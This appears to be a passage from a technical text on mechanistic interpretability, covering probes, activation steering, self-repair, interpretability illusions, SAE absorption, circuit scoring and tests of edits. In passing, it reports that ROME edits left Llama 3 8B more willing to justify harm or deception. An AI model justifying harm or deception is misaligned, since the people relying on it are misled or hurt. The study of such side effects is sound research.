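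Real networks can hold a lot of information that they don't use. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 independent directions, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. A probe can read these directions even though the rest of the network can't. A probe is also trained on the correct answers, so it may learn to combine activations in a way that the network never learned.

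### Four ways to correct a triage model

*Interpretability without actionability*, the study that tried to correct Steerling-8B, is the most direct test of whether readable information helps with editing. It used 400 short medical cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 with a hazard that needed action. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case.

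Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations at layer 23 reached an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the probability that it ranks a hazardous case above a harmless one. The researchers call this difference between the probe's performance and the model's output a knowledge-action gap, and they tried to close it in four ways.

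In Steerling, the researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. The Steerling results cover only the physician's cases. In Qwen, they trained an SAE at layer 14 and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average strength in the cases the model had caught. They also subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones, and added the resulting direction to the last token at layer 22, where the two groups differed most in how highly the model ranked words such as "emergency". In a separate experiment, they did the same at layer 23, calling the direction a *separator vector*.

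| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
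| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The researchers conclude that language models encode near-perfect knowledge of the task, that current methods correct at most a minority of errors, and that steering activations may have fundamental limits. The weaknesses of the individual experiments matter a good deal to these conclusions.

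The Steerling result may mostly reflect chance. Almost all concept strengths (99.92%) were already below 0.01, so setting random concepts to 0 was a very small edit, yet it changed 55 of 132 answers. Afterwards, the model caught 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught. The new answers were therefore almost unrelated to the old ones, as we would expect if the model had answered each case again at random. The researchers sampled the baseline answers at temperature 1.0 and mention deterministic answers only for the last two experiments. Among the edits to hazard concepts, switching them off also gave the best result, although this should have made the model miss more hazards if the concepts worked as their association with hazards suggests. This experiment gives no sign that concept steering helped, but it is too noisy to rule out a modest effect.

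The SAE was poor, with 16,384 features but only 62,662 token activations to learn from, fewer than four per feature and all from the same 400 cases. About 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with a target of 80 or 160 in the SAEs that He and colleagues trained. In all, 3,695 features had a statistically significant association with hazards, so the 20 that the researchers clamped were a small part of whatever the SAE had found. The complete absence of change is also suspicious. According to the paper, the edit rebuilt the residual stream through the SAE's decoder. Errors in the rebuilt stream should have altered at least a few answers. The edit may have been extremely small, or it may never have reached the model.

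The separator vector did best. At strength 5 it gained a net 10 cases, while a random direction lost a net 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. They also built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. Since the comparison counts only hazards, a vector that made the model recommend urgent care to everybody would get a perfect score.

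The gap is smaller than it looks because the researchers detected warnings by searching the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor". This search missed answers that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. About 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed were therefore probably detected, and some of the 19 corrections may be only changes in wording.

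The probe had an easier task than the model. Most of the hazards came from the physician's cases and most of the harmless cases from real messages, so a classifier that recognised only who had written a case would reach an AUROC of 83%. The probe did much better, but it scored 96% even at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, so it may have relied largely on vocabulary. An AUROC is also not comparable with a detection rate, because a model can rank every case correctly and still miss half of the hazards if its warning threshold is too high.

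Tests on two models, one task and a weak SAE are not enough to establish a fundamental limit. They support the narrower result that a probe can be very accurate at a layer where adding a related direction corrects only a minority of errors. This agrees with AxBench, where linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly.

### Later layers that make up for a deletion

The researchers suspect that Qwen's later layers compensated for the SAE edits. Such compensation, called *self-repair*, does happen, but it has usually been partial and erratic when measured, so it does not convincingly explain a result of exactly zero.

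*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score, or logit, of the model's preferred next token. The *total effect* is the change in that score when the experimenters replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because damage can spread to later layers.

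When McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention sublayer of layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less when the attention that supported this token was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing this kind of compensation.

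Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected and predicted the right token better without the head.

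Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller than the old one, $S$, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

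Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Deleting the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few of these neurons often accounted for much of the repair, though the neurons differed between prompts.

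### Backups and counterweights

In one well-studied case, repair hides a deletion almost completely. GPT-2 Small can finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the difference between the two names' scores by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

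An explanation that listed only the name movers would describe the intact model correctly but badly mispredict its behaviour after those heads were deleted. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any measurement of single heads in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The experimenter has to specify which heads to remove first, which someone planning a deletion already knows.

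The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components are active all along and oppose the part that the experimenter deletes. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal of these core neurons by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, a neuron has its normal value for the statement. At −1, it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

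$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the component contributes −1.5 in the normal model and 0.5 once the core signal is gone. A researcher who looked only at the deletion would see a gain of 2 and might call it repair, although the component followed the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which makes them *counterweights*, and the other 16 reinforced the core.

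A fixed slope is encouraging for editors because it makes compensation predictable. Lines fitted at three doses gave good predictions for doses in between, and the size of the slope correlated with how closely the component's input weights matched the core's output (a rank correlation of 0.73). However, the main experiments covered a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components that write words about truth or falsehood. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all seven as counterweights. These results don't rule out heads that actually switch on.

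How much a model compensates may depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of name task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They disabled just enough heads in each model to remove 0.5 from the right name's lead. The smallest model made up for all of the loss, while 0.38 of it remained in the largest. Much of the difference came from heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. These heads subtracted 1.1 from the lead in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest could recover less by reducing their effect.

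On this evidence, tests on small models may exaggerate how strongly later layers will resist an edit in a large model. But the evidence covers only one simple task and two families of older models, one of them Pythia.

Compensation also occurs after changes to the weights. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

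### Routes that the network does not normally use

An edit can also succeed by a route that plays no part in the network's usual computation, as Claude's edits to the car in the valley did. Later predictions based on the supposed mechanism may then fail. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate such a route with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output $y$:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

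The first hidden entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes information from the input to the output.

Let the network run on $x = 1$, so that $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0, 1)$, and copy part of its state from a run on $x = 5$, where $\mathbf{h} = (5, 0, 5)$. Copying the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now copy only the part of the state that lies along the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $\mathbf{v}$ is

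$$\big((4,0,4)\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)\,\mathbf{v} = (2, 2, 0).$$

The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit has its full effect without changing the entry that carries the signal. The first entry supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the second, which is normally inactive, passes it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the two names. DAS learns by gradient descent which direction of an activation to copy. They searched both the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream just after the MLP. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead disappeared when they copied the direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order.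 A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Copied from the other prompt | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the learned direction had a large effect that mostly vanished once the researchers removed the part that cannot reach the MLP's output. Copying the whole activation, which contains that direction, slightly favoured the correct name. In the residual stream, all three interventions had similar effects, so the direction learned there probably carries the order of the names. The researchers also found an effective direction in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

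### The link to fact editing

ROME's rank-one update, $W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$, is closely related to such patches. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, it adds $(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}$ to the MLP's output. Subtracting $(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$ from the activation adds $-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,W\mathbf{v}$. The two additions nearly match if $W\mathbf{v} = c\,\mathbf{a}$ for some $c > 0$ and $-c\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})$ is close to $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{x}$.

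Both conditions are fairly easy to meet. Makelov and colleagues split $\mathbf{v}$ into a part that $W$ maps to $\mathbf{a}$ and a part that $W$ maps to zero. The second part has no effect on $W\mathbf{v}$, so they could adjust it until $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ had roughly the right value. In GPT-2 XL, they could often imitate ROME's edits this way across a wide range of layers. When they removed the second part, the imitation failed, with rewrite scores below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success.

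A rank-one edit can therefore insert a fact through an MLP that has no role in recalling it. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits also succeed in layers where tracing detects little sign of the fact. But the construction shows only that an edit can work this way. In a layer that does store the fact, an edit might still work by changing what is stored there.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

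Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and they object to both the test and the experiments.

Their main argument uses the toy network. The third entry, (0, 0, 1), is supposed to be the faithful direction, but it is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying only along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even the faithful direction looks like an illusion.

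The result depends on scaling. If we first stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The suspect direction also passes, because the toy network has only one output and the connected part of any direction points the same way. In this network, the test cannot separate the two cases with or without stretching. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

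The second objection is that the patch in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead over the wrong name without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so an edit to one component matters if it removes half of the lead, even if it rarely changes the answer.

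The objection to the factual-recall experiments is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model output "Rome" would therefore pass the test. The name task does not have this problem because its test prompts used new names and sentences.

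Neither side disputes that copying a direction can change the output through activations that stay nearly constant in normal use. So a successful edit along a learned direction does not establish that the network normally uses it.

Newer work traces many surprisingly large effects to how researchers train the directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, in published results, copying a learned part of a state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying the parts add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if copying the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

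In the toy network, where the sum is exact, copying the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. For these inputs, a search for the direction with the largest effect would find roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Copying only the part of the state along that direction raises the output by 8.3, to 9.3, and copying the rest would lower it by 4.3. The output of 9.3 is further from the prediction than it would have been without the search.

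DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model tested on film reviews, the direction DAS learned in the last activation before the output had three times the effect of changing the whole review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the expected effect instead of exceeding it, the results across fourteen models moved close to the expected value.

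### Features that do not match concepts

Sometimes the prediction about the network is right, but the experimenter edits a unit that does not match its label. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses features for the first letter of a word to examine two such faults in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

One fault is *feature splitting*, in which a concept that has a single feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. To detect it, the researchers train probes limited to $k$ SAE features and check whether accuracy jumps when $k$ increases by one. The probe for words beginning with L improved markedly with two features instead of one, while the probe for N hardly changed. Deleting one "begins with L" feature would so leave part of the concept in place. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features.

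In *absorption*, a general feature is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature represents that content instead. The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages this. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "begins with L" and (0, 1) for the meaning "lion", so the activation for the word "lion" is (1, 1). Two features can rebuild this activation with a strength of 1 each, but a single "lion" feature that points along (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it alone with a strength of 1.41. The second solution has fewer active features and a smaller total strength, so training pushes the SAE towards it, and the "begins with L" feature is inactive on the word "lion".

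An edit now goes wrong in two ways. Clamping "begins with L" to 0 changes nothing on this word because the feature is already at 0, so the network can still read the first letter from the activation. Clamping "lion" to 0 removes the whole vector (1, 1), including the first letter, although the feature is labelled only as the animal. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary with fewer active features can therefore be worse for editing, even though it is easier to read.

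The reconstruction error causes a similar problem, because it may contain part of the concept and experimenters usually add it back when they clamp a feature. If an activation has a component of 3 along the direction that later layers read, and the SAE assigns 2 to the labelled feature and leaves 1 in the error, switching the feature off still leaves a third of the signal. No edit to the dictionary's features can target that remainder, because none of them represents it.

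Changing the network's weights can also make a dictionary out of date. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of the active features in a fixed SAE, even though the model predicted text slightly better than before. An engineer who edits the weights and then uses the old dictionary to plan the next edit may be relying on an inaccurate description of the network.

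### States that no input produces

Other edits besides strong steering can also push activations outside their normal range. Rushing and Nanda warn that models have not been trained to respond sensibly to such activations, and that some apparent self-repair may only be a side effect of them. In Pythia-160M, setting one head in the last layer to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even where the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP sublayer came after this head, so the increase could only have come from normalisation.

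Deleting a component by setting it to zero can be an extreme edit. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, suppose a neuron has the value 10 for a true statement and 8 for the matching false one, so the neutral point is 9. Starting from the true statement, setting the neuron to a value $v$ corresponds to a dose of $\lambda = v - 9$. Setting it to zero is therefore a dose of −9, which is nine times as far from the neutral point as the false statement, at −1. The straight-line rule no longer applies at such doses because the responses of later components level off beyond −1.

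The strongest concept setting in the triage experiments had the same problem. The researchers set Steerling's hazard concepts to 1.0, the top of the scale, but the highest strength any concept reached on the 400 cases was 0.628.

Using values from real inputs avoids these extremes, but it does not guarantee a normal state. The toy network that copies numbers can only produce states of the form $(x, 0, x)$. The patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ copied only values from a real run, but it still created the state $(3, 2, 1)$, which does not have this form.

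## How to test whether an edit worked for the reason the explanation gave

Even if an edit avoids these problems and changes the network's behaviour as the experimenter hoped, the explanation behind it may still be wrong. A yes-or-no answer can change in only one way, and many unrelated disturbances may change it, so an edit that aims to change one can easily succeed by accident. A result that the explanation predicts and rival explanations do not is better evidence.

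Before running the edit, the experimenter has to predict which outputs will change, by roughly how much, and which will stay the same. They also have to choose the edit's location and strength in advance, because someone who tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work by luck, has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of finding at least one that does.

The edit also has to beat a random edit of the same size and simple alternatives such as rescaling all the token scores. A random vector of the same length isn't always a fair control. In the hidden activations of GPT-2 Small's MLPs, a random vector has on average only a quarter of its squared length in directions that reach the MLP's output, so a learned direction may beat it just by avoiding directions that don't. A fairer control would be a random vector restricted to directions that affect the output.

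The experimenter should test the edit on new inputs, because a direction fitted to some examples may work only on those examples. The triage study did not use new inputs to test its separator vector. The experimenter also has to look for changes that nobody predicted, including changes on inputs far from the target.

### Two subcircuits of one network

A toy experiment from 2026 illustrates how far edits can help choose between explanations. The experimenters looked for a subcircuit, a subset of a small network's nodes and connections, that would explain the network's behaviour. Candidate subcircuits 34 and 44 matched the full network equally well on ordinary inputs, noisy inputs and inputs outside the usual range.

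The experimenters then edited nodes inside and outside the subcircuit. For each node inside it, they made the same edit in the subcircuit and in the full network, and compared how the outputs changed. Editing a node outside it should have made little difference to the full network's output.

| Edited nodes | Values in the normal range | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the subcircuit** | 34 followed the network slightly more closely than 44 | Most subcircuits passed |
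| **Outside the subcircuit** | Little effect, and both passed | All subcircuits failed |

The extreme edits inside the subcircuit probably revealed little because the network uses tanh. Since tanh(3) = 0.995 and tanh(6) = 0.99999, two very different states can lead to almost the same output.

Subcircuit 34 did better on average across the four conditions, but the experimenters considered the gap too small to be conclusive. The failures outside the subcircuits are hard to interpret. If no input produces such extreme values, the excluded nodes may be irrelevant in normal use, but they might still matter under a strong edit.

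### Many explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation is *identifiable* if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this for a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, so it is small enough to try every subcircuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons of each of these subcircuits could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

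Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions did not identify a single explanation either.

XOR has only four inputs, so apart from added noise there are just 16 pairs of base and source inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with subcircuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks.

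Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Rival explanations are harmless to someone editing a network as long as they predict the same result for the planned edit. If they disagree, the most informative experiment is an edit for which their predictions differ.

### Limiting the translation

The number of explanations that fit a network also depends on how freely researchers may translate its activations into the explanation's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted translation can match any algorithm to any network, assuming, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The translation can then act like a lookup table that identifies the inputs and supplies an activation that gives the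 predicted answer.

Testing a translation on held-out inputs can reveal that it has only memorised its examples, since a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. On the name task, the flexible translations failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

Another remedy is to restrict the translation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. *Constructive abstraction* adds this requirement by dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the explanation and one for the rest. But concepts seldom correspond to separate neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before dividing them. Unless they restrict the transformation too, it brings back the freedom in choosing a translation that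 the blocks were meant to limit.

Some evidence supports the usual practice of allowing only linear transformations. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. During a language model's training, the score on the name task using linear transformations also rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while flexible transformations scored almost perfectly from the start. But linear transformations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector.

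### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers often score a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the right answer's lead remains:

$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{lead with only the circuit}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{lead in the full model}]}\times 100\%.$$

The best-known circuit, for the name task in GPT-2 Small, originally scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the details of this test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Disabling individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. The score fell when they disabled components at every token, or replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of average values. Some choices gave scores below 0%.

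Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both with only the circuit. Averaging the leads before dividing gives 2/2.5 = 80%, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%.

Miller and colleagues explain part of this sensitivity with a small transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt does no harm, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under this second test. Anyone planning to edit a model should therefore score the circuit with the same kind of replacement that the edit will use.

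The choice of examples and settings also affects which circuit researchers find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three models and three tasks. The average overlap between two circuits, calculated as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections.

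Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model asked to name a later year, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits were almost equally accurate (their outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs) but shared only three connections. The researchers recommend reporting a measure of stability with every circuit. However, their overlap score counts weak and strong connections equally, so a core of important connections may be more stable than the score suggests.

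### Locating variables, and the carried one

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on the same tasks, with the same source inputs for the interventions. It includes random circuits as controls and a private test set. One part measures how well a method can locate a variable, such as the carry in an addition. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one and gives 42, while 30 + 47 carries nothing. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 32.

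The table shows the percentage of such edits to Llama 3.1 8B that gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers. DAS learns a direction for each variable, while the two methods below it select from existing neurons or SAE features.

| Method | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 | 69 | 52 |
| Selected neurons | 57 | 64 | 52 |
| Selected SAE features | 56 | 64 | 41 |
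| Whole activation | 49 | 52 | 35 |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is trained to maximise the same agreement that the benchmark measures. Neurons and SAE features were also selected using this measure, yet the SAE features did no better than neurons. No method located the carry variable well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have one or may represent it non-linearly.

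A higher score would not have settled the question. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) controlled the carry in the same Llama model with a linear map only slightly more flexible than the rotation DAS uses. They then found strong evidence that the model does not use the variable they seemed to have located.

A toy network illustrates how this can happen. Its activation is $(d, t)$, where $d$ is 1 if the sum has a carry and −1 if not, and $t$ is the finished answer. The output is $t$, and nothing reads $d$. Now translate the activation into the coordinates $a = d$ and $b = t - 5d$. Copying $a$ from another sum while keeping $b$ gives

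$$t' = t + 5\,(d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{base}}).$$

The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 has none. Copying from the second sum to the first changes the answer to 91 − 10 = 81, as the carry explanation predicts. The other combinations of carry and no carry also match its predictions. Yet the network never uses $d$ to compute its answer. The map has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that controls the output, a combination the researchers call a *parasite feature*.

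A useful control is to try the same method on an explanation that must be false. For example, replacing the 5 with 3.5 would make the carry change the answer by 7, which makes no sense as a way to add. In the real model, the researchers could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10. In another model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was plural.

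They also removed the two directions their map used for the carry. Llama's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs. This does not rule out that the model uses these directions, because the drop is larger than the usual variation between random pairs and later layers may have hidden some of the damage. Forbidding maps that lengthen vectors would exclude the factor of 5 in the toy network, but the researchers proved that parasite features can also occur with pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

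### An automatic search for side effects

All these tests look for the predicted change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for changes that nobody predicted. The search groups related prompts and has the original and the edited model answer each one freely. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

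A second language model then scores how well each answer to a set of new prompts fits the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote the answer. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models, after a statistical correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5%. Another language model summarises the hypotheses that passed.

Pope and colleagues checked the method by giving a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated group of prompts identified the persona. They then applied the search to three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed, with the number tested in brackets.

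| Change to the model | Statements about values and personality (135) | Prompts meant to elicit stereotypes (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

After ROME edits meant to change ten facts in Llama 3 8B, the model often brought up politics in Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edited facts had probably spread into unrelated answers. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception, although standard yes-or-no questions about its values and personality showed almost no change.

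The search finds only differences that the chosen prompts bring out. For example, the unlearned model seemed unchanged on statements about values but gave vaguer and less accurate answers about people and other named subjects. The search can also miss rare failures entirely. A hypothesis that combines several differences may pass because of only one of them, and the final summaries are not themselves statistically tested.

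The persona check was also easier than the real task. Under its hypotheses, an answer from the changed model ranked above one from the original 94% of the time, compared with only 63% to 71% under the hypotheses for the ROME edits. Success with obvious personas therefore does not show how many subtle side effects the search misses. Finding a side effect also does not explain what caused it. Running the same search on a model with random weight changes of equal size would help to separate the spread of edited facts from general damage.

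### An invented edit and its random control

Suppose the lender's engineers have found a feature labelled "listed postcode". They predict that switching it off will make the network approve 100 particular applicants out of 1,000 new ones and leave the other 900 decisions unchanged. They write down the names before the test. For comparison, they also make 20 random edits of the same size, using only directions that affect the network's output. They choose the edit strength on a separate set of applicants and use it for every edit.

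| Applicants | Number | Decisions flipped by the edit | Decisions flipped by a random edit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused, predicted to flip** | 100 | 62 | 60 |
| **Refused, predicted to stay** | 300 | 171 | 174 |
| **Approved, predicted to stay** | 600 | 30 | 33 |

The edit produced 62% of the predicted changes, compared with 50% in the lender's earlier test, but the random edits produced 60%. Seven of the 20 random edits did at least as well as the real one, so if the feature were no better than a random direction, the chance of a result this good would be about (7 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 38%. The network may refuse people only when several signals occur together, with almost any change of this size breaking the combination.

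The edit might still have picked out the right people. It flipped 62% of the refusals that should have changed and 57% of those that should not, a difference of 5 percentage points. For the random edits, the figures are 60% and 58%, a difference of 2 points. That leaves an advantage of 3 points for the postcode feature. The standard error of the edit's own difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{100}+\frac{0.57\times0.43}{300}} \approx 0.056,$$

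or 5.6 points, so the advantage could easily be chance. If the edit had flipped the same 62 applicants but only 15 of the other 300 refusals, the difference would have been 57 points, far more than the random edits achieved on average.
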